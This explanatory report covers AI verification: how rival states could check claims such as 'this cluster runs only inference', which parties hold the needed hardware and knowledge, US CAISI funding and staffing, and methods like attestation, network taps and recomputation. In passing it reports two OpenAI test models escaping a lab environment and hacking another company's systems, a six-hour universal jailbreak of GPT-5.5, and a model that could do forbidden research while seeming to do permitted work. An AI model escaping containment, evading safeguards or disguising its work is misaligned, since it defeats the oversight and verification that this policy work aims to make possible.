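# Public-private collaboration on research into AI verification

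## What AI verification is and who would have to build it

AI verification is the practice of checking whether a claim about the development or use of an AI system is true, using evidence that the party being checked cannot easily fake. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists claims about how a developer built a system, which safety tests the developer ran, what the finished system does in use, and how much computing power it relies on. The field borrows from arms control, computer security and hardware engineering. It calls for public-private collaboration because governments, AI companies, chip designers, data center operators and charitable funders each have something the work needs and the others lack.

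Suppose two rival states agree that each may keep running its existing AI models in certain large data centers but may not train new ones there. Neither will let the other's inspectors examine its models, because the inspectors might learn how to copy or attack them. Each state must therefore verify that the other is complying without seeing the other's models.

Developers produce a model by training it. A program works through enormous amounts of text, code and other data and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. Both take place on AI chips, processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than ordinary ones, and a cluster is a large group of these chips wired together. The claim here is "This cluster is used only for inference."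 The state that runs the cluster is the prover, and the state that wants to check the claim is the verifier. In this case each state is both, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says some agreements require.

A claim has to be precise to be checked. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of such claims: that a cluster is used only for inference, that the model running on it is a specific one that has passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data.

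### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence would come from the chips and the machinery around them, not from the model. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, cannot yet give outsiders reliable proof of how those work. Chips are easier to monitor and control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reasons that frontier AI needs huge numbers of them, that large data centers are easier to spot than data or algorithms, and that chips can be counted and their activity measured. Sellers can also withhold chips, which is harder to do with algorithms because anyone can copy them. The supply is concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

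The two states could draw on five kinds of evidence to check the inference-only claim. In attestation, the chip issues a signed report of the code and settings it is running, and the machine's operator should not be able to forge the signature. In recomputation, the prover keeps a record of the cluster's work, and the parties re-run a random sample to see whether the results match the record. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable, so the verifier need not rely on the prover's own logs.

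Power and usage readings are cruder. Different types of work use the chips in different patterns, so a verifier may be able to infer the type of work from the power draw, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that a meter outside the chip cannot confirm what happens inside the computation. The fifth kind of evidence is the verdict of an AI inspector, a trusted AI system that reads the prover's secret files, gives an answer as short as "the agreement was not breached", and then loses all memory of them.

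Harack and colleagues regard every tool of this sort as imperfect and expect verifiers to combine several. They call this approach cooperative verification because the prover has to take part. They distinguish it from unilateral verification, which covers satellite images, intelligence work and anything else that needs nobody's permission. An inference-only agreement would need both, because a verifier could check every declared cluster without error and still miss a data center that the other state never declared.

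The two states could sign such an agreement without this technology, but the terms would be worse. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in August 2026 that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. In the example, the two states would have to either admit inspectors, which both refuse to do, or switch off the inference that both wanted to keep.

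### The five parties

Checking even this one claim requires trustworthy attestation built into the chip, which only the chip's designer can provide. Someone also has to let an unfamiliar device onto the network of a working data center. The verifier needs to know what ordinary inference looks like on a modern cluster, which the companies that run the largest models know best. A government has to decide how much certainty it would accept from a rival. The table sets out the positions of the five main parties. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable models, and a hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centers and rents out or uses their computing power.

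| Party | What it controls | What it wants from verification | What it fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The power to make and enforce agreements; intelligence on undeclared data centers; the decision on which claims an agreement needs | Confidence that a rival is keeping its word; limits narrow enough to leave useful AI running | Exposure of weak points in military or industrial systems; rules that bind its own companies and not the rival's |
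| Frontier labs | Models, training code, records of what each cluster did, and the engineers who understand them | Assurance that competitors accept the same limits; credibility with customers and regulators | Loss of the technical insights on which their lead depends |
| Chip designers | The design of the chip and its firmware, including the means of attestation | Chips that security-conscious customers will trust | Extra cost and delay; buyers who suspect a hidden back door |
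| Hyperscalers | Buildings, servers, networks, power supply and usage logs; hardware they could lend for testing | One set of checks that satisfies many customers and regulators | Interrupted service; exposure of customers' data |
| Philanthropy | Money that need not earn a profit | Working technology before a crisis calls for it | Paying for prototypes that nobody installs |

The general fears of states and companies are well documented. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes states' worries that rivals will exploit vulnerabilities in their systems, and companies' worries that competitors will learn their core insights. What chip designers, hyperscalers and funders in particular could lose has to be inferred more from their place in the supply chain, so anyone setting up a collaboration would do well to ask them. These categories also overlap. Google develops frontier models, designs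 its own AI chips and runs some of the world's largest data centers, so it may have three sets of interests, which could conflict.

AI companies guard their secrets, but they might help build tools for inspecting themselves because a lab that slows down or spends heavily on safety loses ground to any lab that does not. If each lab can check that the others are doing the same, they can all take measures that none would take alone. IFP gives the example of companies proving to one another that none of them trains models on certain dangerous virology data. Harack adds a commercial motive, since customers could learn exactly which model is answering them, and the same verification tools might serve for company standards, domestic law and international agreements.

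Small specialist organisations do much of the building. Amodo is assembling a pilot recomputation system, with network taps, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and is separately working on power analysis and ways to wipe a machine's memory. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. These are the firms' own descriptions of work in progress. The nonprofit OpenMined has run a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and the frontier lab Anthropic. According to Harack, the parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data that neither side revealed.

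Such firms have engineers and are willing to work on a product with no obvious market, but they cannot decide on their own what the product should be for. Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most, since some tools can help verify several claims and others only one.

### How the field arose

Amodo dates the start of the field to the month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. That month, researchers from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang et al., 2020). They called on specialists in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help AI developers make claims that outsiders could check.

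Survey reports followed. In 2024 Sastry, Heim and colleagues published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, on how governments can use chips to govern AI, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board drew on that literature the next year. The fullest survey of 2025 came from Harack and colleagues, a team of 27. They sorted possible international agreements into five families and asked how far states could verify each, both now and after five years of serious effort. They concluded that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common project, but would need the five years to become able to verify rules about the computations inside data centers, including the inference-only agreement.

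That verdict is encouraging, but it comes from a small group of people who work on the problem. Brundage helped write both the 2020 paper and the 2025 survey, and he, Harack and Trager also sat on the expert roundtable that informed the UN brief. Even so, the UN brief records no consensus. Estimates for hardware that rival states could use to check on each other ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

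*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, brought the subject to a wider public on July 28, 2026. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked into another company's systems. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version of the page lists 1,171 names; IFP later counted over 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

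The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down if the need arises, though some press coverage presented the letter as a call for a slowdown. Some people signed it with reservations. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panic. The signatories asked for "technical and governance tools" and never used the word "verification". The argument that these tools had to include ways of checking compliance came mainly from specialists in the field.

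OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government alongside other labs (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied by publication. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted the OpenAI and Anthropic statements as endorsements of the letter. That seems fair, but neither company promised money, staff or hardware in the statements Gold quotes.

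In August, IFP published 23 recommendations on the risks of automated AI research, six of them about verification technology. The central one is an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which industry would lead jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with AI companies. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026), though the older name is still more familiar. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries might turn broad goals into checkable claims and develop verification methods that both would trust.

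Diplomacy between the two countries has meanwhile gone ahead without verification. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. Two months later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This kind of promise may be harder to check than others, since Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work.

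### A young and very small field

IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. About 25 times as many signed the July letter. IFP also judges that no AI verification technology is mature and that most of the promising ones have yet to reach the working prototype stage.

Harack sounds more hopeful when he writes that the approach OpenMined and its partners demonstrated could be used at scale today. The two judgements are compatible because they involve different potential cheaters. The partners in that demonstration wanted it to succeed, and it relied on confidential computing, a commercial technology that runs code in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on it to withstand a determined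 attack by the United States or China. In the inference-only agreement, the prover is roughly that kind of state, and it keeps the chips in its own buildings.

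## What government lacks, and what only government can bring

Building equipment that could check whether such a state keeps its commitments would take specialists, hardware and money. CAISI, the American agency that IFP wants to jointly lead the work, is short of all three. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it mainly tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. By May 2026 it had finished more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Testing models is different work from verifying what runs on a cluster. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for CAISI in March include spreading American AI and tracking competition with China, but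 not checking compliance with an agreement.

CAISI also lacks the private knowledge that companies have about the chips and clusters it would have to understand. Congress could provide the money and hardware in one budget, and higher pay would attract some of the people CAISI needs. Neither the budget nor the pay would give it the source code of a chip's firmware, which belongs to the chip's designer.

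### Money

Congress instructed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in fiscal year 2026, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base of $11 million for CAISI, while IFP has put the center's operational budget at $15 million. NIST does not report CAISI's staff separately, but it counts 93 positions across all its AI work. IFP recommends 184 people for CAISI alone, about twice that number.

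For 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, and add 34 positions. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment. Of the $16 million increase, NIST assigned $11 million to rapid testing of AI systems, $5 million to research and published evaluations, and nothing specifically to verification technology.

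Outside proposals are much higher. IFP treats its own figure of $84 million as a minimum and cites a similar range from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The largest of these plans, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

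| Body or proposal | Money per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $10–11 million | Current budget |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2027 | $27 million, with 34 new posts | Administration's request |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | Recommendation |
| IFP | At least $84 million, with 184 staff | Recommendation |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Recommendation |
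| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Draft bill of June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Implied by the comparison below |

CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If this rough comparison is right, Britain already spends about as much on its institute as IFP wants the United States to spend.

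Congress has made some progress on giving CAISI a legal basis and much less on funding it. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In late November he still hoped the House would pass the summer's AI bill before Democrats take control of the chamber on January 3, 2027. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the text would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

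Even if the bill passes, it only authorises the spending, and Congress must provide the money through a separate appropriation. The House's draft appropriation gives NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, according to Gates and Szakal, down from $844 million in 2026, so CAISI would have to grow while its parent agency's laboratory funding shrinks. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing funding bills on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year they were meant to cover. Anyone planning a collaboration now would be safer assuming that CAISI will have about $10 million rather than $84 million.

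### Hardware

IFP estimates that an up-to-date AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. CAISI's requested increase for 2027 includes $1.8 million for equipment, which is not enough to buy one rack.

CAISI can rent computing power from a cloud company to test a model, but renting works poorly for verification research. Engineers need to open the server, cut into its cables, replace its firmware and sometimes ruin it, and no cloud company lets an ordinary customer do that. The hardware shortage is still the easiest of the four to fix, because government can buy hardware or borrow it from hyperscalers that have plenty.

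### People

The work needs people who have trained or served frontier models on thousands of chips, and people who have designed AI chips or written their firmware. The 34 posts in NIST's request include AI research scientists, evaluation scientists and two "senior cyber offense" specialists, but none of the job titles mentions chips or hardware. The Commerce Department does have semiconductor experts in its CHIPS Program Office, which IFP considers the best in government. But Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in February 2025 that NIST was about to dismiss its probationary employees, including most of the staff of its Chips for America program and many at the AI Safety Institute.

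Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. NIST budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 for each of the new technical posts. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what private industry offers even to AI workers of median ability. It also says that federal hiring is slow. Hiring for work with intelligence agencies takes even longer, because candidates need a background investigation to get a security clearance. The field is also so small that even an employer that paid well would soon have to train its own specialists.

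Conflict-of-interest rules can cost a candidate more than the salary gap. Federal officials generally may not work on matters in which they have a financial stake, and AI companies give employees much of their pay in shares. Someone who leaves a frontier lab to oversee the industry may have to give up those shares just as they are becoming valuable.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. He moved across the country and gave up equity in Anthropic to take the job. The administration pushed him out after four days, according to Tom's Hardware. Mitchell (2026) broke the story in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, and a department official told her only that Commerce had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that Burns's ties to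 Anthropic worried White House officials. That explanation is plausible, since the administration was in open conflict with the company. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons. By early June Anthropic, whose equity Burns had given up, had filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Transformer gives as $900 billion.

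Burns had the experience that CAISI needs and had accepted the financial sacrifice, but the career that gave him that experience seems to have disqualified him. This is discouraging for other candidates. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*), and in November the center still had no permanent leader.

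The job has also become less attractive. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found in July that CAISI had the right expertise but had played only a minor part in the government's decisions to put export controls on two Anthropic models and to delay, then approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In its budget request, NIST aimed to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, or four without the extra money it requested. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing, according to ABC News. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices. Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. Researchers at labs might still hesitate to join a team with no permanent director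 and no recent publications.

Government can borrow people instead of hiring them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements, and IFP wants CAISI to place its own staff inside frontier labs. Borrowing may also be politically easier than hiring. Within weeks of Burns's removal, Transformer relayed a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, possibly with several Anthropic employees working inside the agency. However, borrowed staff eventually leave, and while in government they still have a loyalty to the company that pays them.

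### Knowledge that belongs to companies

Each kind of evidence for the inference-only claim depends on something that a company keeps private. A verifier has to know how a chip's firmware protects the signing key to trust the chip's attestation. An engineer placing a network tap needs the cluster's layout, or training traffic may run along an unmonitored cable. A verifier recomputing results needs the original software, because small differences in how a cluster does its arithmetic can change the answer.

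Companies keep secret some of what outsiders would need to tell training from inference. Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour what worked. Much of this training consists of the model answering questions, so from outside it can look like inference. IFP says people outside the companies still have a poor understanding of how the scale of this method affects what models can do. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data.

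Hiring former company employees only partly solves this problem. Engineers bring their skill, but they still owe their old employer confidentiality, and their knowledge of a cluster goes out of date when the company builds the next one.

Even a skilled outside tester can examine only what a company makes available. Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISI and a strong technical reputation. In April 2026 its staff examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all of them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticizes this outcome because it left the public with only the company's word that the fix worked.

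A government could try to force companies to share what they know. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Officials would then know more about what companies are doing, which would be an improvement. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it, according to the policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer. But a verification project needs an engineer who will explain why last week's firmware update broke the prototype and keep answering questions for a year, and that kind of help is hard to get by legal order.

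### What companies cannot supply

A company can build a device that detects hidden training with some probability, but it cannot say what probability is good enough. If a device would miss training runs shorter than a week, whether that matters depends on what a rival could gain in a week, what American intelligence would notice anyway, and what the other state would demand in return for a stricter check. These are questions for negotiators and intelligence analysts. The government's knowledge of what agreements need is one of three reasons IFP gives for official involvement in AIVEC. The others are the government's power to draw leading companies into close cooperation and the confidence that its participation would create.

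Intelligence agencies also provide the part of verification that doesn't require the prover's cooperation. IFP wants them to look for undeclared data centers using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. It compares this to how they track nuclear material to support international inspectors.

The same agencies are the best available stand-ins for the opponent. Frontier labs and security firms employ excellent hackers, but few have practised the attacks that a state could mount on equipment in its own buildings, with years to prepare and control over everything that enters. This is why IFP wants intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data center. However, an agency may report that a device fails but refuse to explain how.

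Government has also built verification technology before there was a market for it. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Project Vela in 1959 to develop ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, built detectors for its satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty four years after the project began. IFP treats Vela as a model for a new program at ARPA's successor, DARPA. Vela is a good precedent for the timing and funding of such a program, but a weaker one for the technology. Instruments can pick up the radiation and shock waves from a nuclear explosion from far away, whereas a distant observer of an AI training run can detect little beyond heat and power use. The laboratories' more relevant experience may be in designing instruments that two hostile states can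 both accept.

The case for government as convener is less certain. Every major American frontier lab has agreed to give CAISI early access to its models, so the companies do respond to its requests. But IFP accepts that a philanthropic project could set up AIVEC without government involvement, and says only that official leadership "may be necessary" for deep cooperation among the labs.

Democratic legitimacy is harder to replace. If an agreement required companies to move chips and researchers away from dangerous work, somebody would have to decide what counted as dangerous and impose the cost. IFP argues that only accountable political leaders have the standing to coordinate this. But a public agency does not automatically have that standing. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry.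 A rival government or a sceptical Congress would also have reason to discount a verdict from an agency that does not publish its work.

### Whether government should build it alone

The argument for keeping the work inside government is serious. Companies would otherwise help design the instruments that later check them, and they could steer the design to suit their own products. A public team would keep its knowledge if a company lost interest, and it could work with secret intelligence from the start. CAISI+ is the closest thing to a plan for this approach, although the Federation of American Scientists designed it mainly for evaluating dangerous models.

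A variant would solve most of the hiring problem by avoiding the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center, which an outside organisation runs for the government with public money. Los Alamos and Sandia are both centers of this kind. Such a laboratory can usually pay more and hire faster than a federal agency, and its staff would be somewhat further from the politics that ended Burns's appointment.

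Neither plan would give government the knowledge that private companies hold. A government laboratory with a billion dollars would still have to ask the chip designer how the firmware works and ask a hyperscaler for permission to attach its device to a working cluster. Without their help, it might build a device that worked on its own test rack but that no data center could use. Time is also short. IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and Congress has yet to authorise a larger CAISI, let alone fund a new laboratory. The argument for in-house work better supports the conclusion that government must be able to judge the technology independently, which takes far fewer people than building it.

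### What government staff must do themselves

Some tasks lose their value if a partner does them. Government staff should write the claim that the technology has to verify and set the standard for passing, because the builders would tend to choose a claim that their product can already meet. Government staff should also control the test plan, choose the red team and see its raw results. They need their own hardware to repeat a sample of the partners' experiments.

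This takes at least one person who has written chip firmware and one who has run large training jobs. Suppose a partner reports that its network tap caught 99 out of 100 attempts to hide training. Someone who has run such jobs will ask whether any of the attempts used reinforcement learning and whether the people hiding the training knew how the tap worked, while a generalist may just record the number. Each post should have a deputy, given how quickly CAISI has lost its directors.

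Government also has to keep the link to intelligence on undeclared data centers and the decision on what to publish. Partners can build the devices, run most of the experiments and maintain the testbeds. The in-house team could be small. Twenty people at the higher of NIST's two technical salaries would cost about $3.4 million a year before benefits and equipment. That is about a third of CAISI's current budget, so without new money the center would have to cut some of its model testing.

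## Agreeing on what the technology must prove

Government staff should decide which claim they want to verify before anyone builds a device, because the claim determines which device is worth building. A network tap can help check a record of training, a record of inference, or the absence of hidden work on the same cluster. Limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips helps with little except showing that no large training run is under way. If two states spent years perfecting that limit and then signed an agreement allowing training on approved data, they would have the wrong tool. This is why Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most. The first activity IFP lists for AIVEC would have members define what they want to verify and when the technology has to be ready.

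### Four things to check

A prover could break the inference-only agreement in several ways. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sort them into four. They adapted their scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries' nuclear declarations are correct and complete. The prover declares its large clusters and the work each one does, and the verifier then checks four statements:

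- Declared uses are accurate (1.A): the cluster really did the work in the record.
- Declared uses follow the rules (1.B): everything in the record is inference.
- Declared clusters have no hidden uses (2.A): no chip time went to work missing from the record.
- There are no undeclared clusters (2.B): the state has not built another large cluster elsewhere.

If all four are true, the prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Smaller projects could go undetected. A prover who wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four the verifier checks least reliably, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. Raising the accuracy of record checks from 95% to 99% does almost nothing to improve detection if the verifier would miss half of all undeclared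 clusters.

Narrower claims need fewer checks. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a state owns, a verifier only has to rule out undeclared clusters. To confirm that customers get the model they paid for, it only has to check that declared uses are accurate. The inference-only agreement is more demanding because the verifier has to show that no training took place anywhere, though it doesn't need to know which model gave each answer. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the field's main challenges.

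Some builders already use this scheme to say what their tools are for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. Its stated targets are inaccurate records and hidden uses of declared clusters. It leaves the other two checks to other tools, so a funder can see what else it would have to pay for.

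### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. The three technical layers are security features inside the AI chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters, which need to be combined with recomputation. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

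Five of the layers need cooperation from companies or from the government that controls them. Chip designers have to provide the security features, and data center operators have to allow the taps and sensors. Employers have to let staff meet the verifier regularly and in private, or whistleblower programs and interviews lose much of their value. Only intelligence work might be effective without the prover's cooperation, so a collaboration without an intelligence agency would have few ways to keep verifying compliance if the other state withdrew its consent.

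Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest because they need no new hardware. They work better when more people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini credits 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce these numbers. That would make both methods less effective for verifying an agreement meant to slow automated AI research.

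### Four claims of rising difficulty

The table compares four claims that an agreement might contain. Agreements that forbid something would also need intelligence work to rule out undeclared clusters.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Partner who must help | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| This cluster is used only for inference | Slow links between groups of chips; power and network readings; recomputation of logged work | Hyperscaler, for access to cables and meters; frontier lab, for sample workloads | Slow links need only minor changes to existing technology; other methods are at the pilot stage |
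| This exact model is being served | The model's weights and settings, with recomputation of some answers; or attestation | Frontier lab; chip designer, for attestation | Research methods work; a pilot is under way |
| Training follows agreed code and data | A full training record; recomputation of sections in a data center that both sides trust | Frontier lab; a host for the trusted data center | Perhaps one to six years away |
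| Training serves only an approved purpose | Review of code and data; testimony from staff; knowledge of how people use the results | Lab staff; intelligence agencies | No known technical method; may be impossible |

Large training runs stand out because chips must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while answering a text question moves little data in or out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The verifier would need physical access but would not have to see any code. Identifying training from power readings is harder because a state would try to disguise it. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper, adds that temporary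 access to sample workloads would help verifiers learn what innocent use looks like.

The inference-only claim is easier to check partly because it rules out little. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, since developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. A cluster could run only inference for a month and still produce the data for a training run elsewhere.

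Checking which model a company is serving requires a more detailed claim. *DiFR* (2025), the method Amodo is using in its pilot, starts from a specification of the weights, the numerical precision, the settings for choosing each word and the seed of the random number generator. The verifier recomputes the output and tests whether any differences are too large to be harmless rounding errors. Honest companies fail this test if the specification is too narrow. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests either wrongly flag providers who have changed their set-up in permitted ways or fail to detect models derived from the claimed one. It proposes listing every authorised set-up in the claim.

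Outsiders can do little of this alone. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for commercial AI services, covers four methods for checking that a provider is serving honestly, and a customer can run only one without the provider's help. In the median case, that method detected an altered model 77.4% of the time, but the customer needs a copy of the original weights to confirm a model's identity, and frontier labs usually keep their weights secret. Even a perfect identity check would not show that the model is safe. An agreement might require the model to have passed certain tests, but MIRI warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

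To check that a model was trained on agreed code and data, the verifier would re-run short sections of the training record and compare the resulting weights. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of doing this in a mutually trusted data center as medium and expect it to take one to six years. They also warn that the verifier may be unable to tell whether the declared record is the only one that could have produced those weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The provider records intermediate results, and the client recomputes selected blocks in a protected part of a chip. The method is meant for a customer who distrusts a supplier, so it would need much tougher testing before rival states relied on it.

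Inspecting a training computation may not reveal its purpose. A lab could train a model on virus data to design vaccines, and someone could later use the same model to design a weapon. The code, data and weights would be identical in both cases. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a related problem with inference. A model capable of forbidden research could do it while appearing to do permitted work. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident this was not happening.

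Negotiators can sometimes replace a rule about purpose with a rule about something measurable. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule against specialised military models might limit the use of weapons data, though they caution that small models may be enough for narrow military uses. IFP's plan for pacing also depends on purpose. It would move computing power away from the most dangerous automated research and towards new applications or work that makes AI safer. Verifiers would have to tell safety research from research that makes models more powerful, and the two often use the same code and chips.

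### Turning a claim into a specification

An engineer needs a specification with numbers to build a device that checks "inference only". The specification has to state what the device must check, the threshold for a violation, the tolerated rates of missed violations and false alarms, how quickly the device must detect a violation, and when the technology must be ready.

The partners need to agree on which types of chip count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. It explains that a threshold can be a total number of operations or a processing speed. A total suits a limit on training runs because a slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for longer.

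Suppose the two states want to prevent any hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations, a figure used here only for illustration. The declared cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice they achieve 40% of that speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the whole cluster performs about 10²⁵ operations in that time. A prover that diverted a tenth of the chips would need about 289 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. The number of days needed is 29 divided by the share of chips diverted.

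The verifier has to detect the diversion early enough for the other state to act. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and in extreme cases demand that the prover switch off the cluster. The table allows 14 days for all this. Its last column covers a prover who splits the forbidden training equally between the declared cluster and an undeclared one. For this case, Baker and colleagues propose halving the threshold for each check, here to 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

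| Share of chips diverted | Days to reach 10²⁵ operations | Latest day for detection | Latest day with the halved threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 15 | Less than 1 |
| Half | 58 | 44 | 15 |
| A quarter | 116 | 102 | 44 |
| A tenth | 289 | 275 | 131 |

With the halved threshold, a verifier that collects records every 30 days and analyses them within two weeks would detect the diversion of a quarter of the chips barely in time. This assumes that the first check after the diversion succeeds; a less reliable check would have to run more often. To detect the diversion of half the chips, the verifier could collect records weekly and finish each analysis within another week. Detecting the diversion of the whole cluster would require a continuous alarm, although this should be the easiest case to notice because the cluster would stop serving its users.

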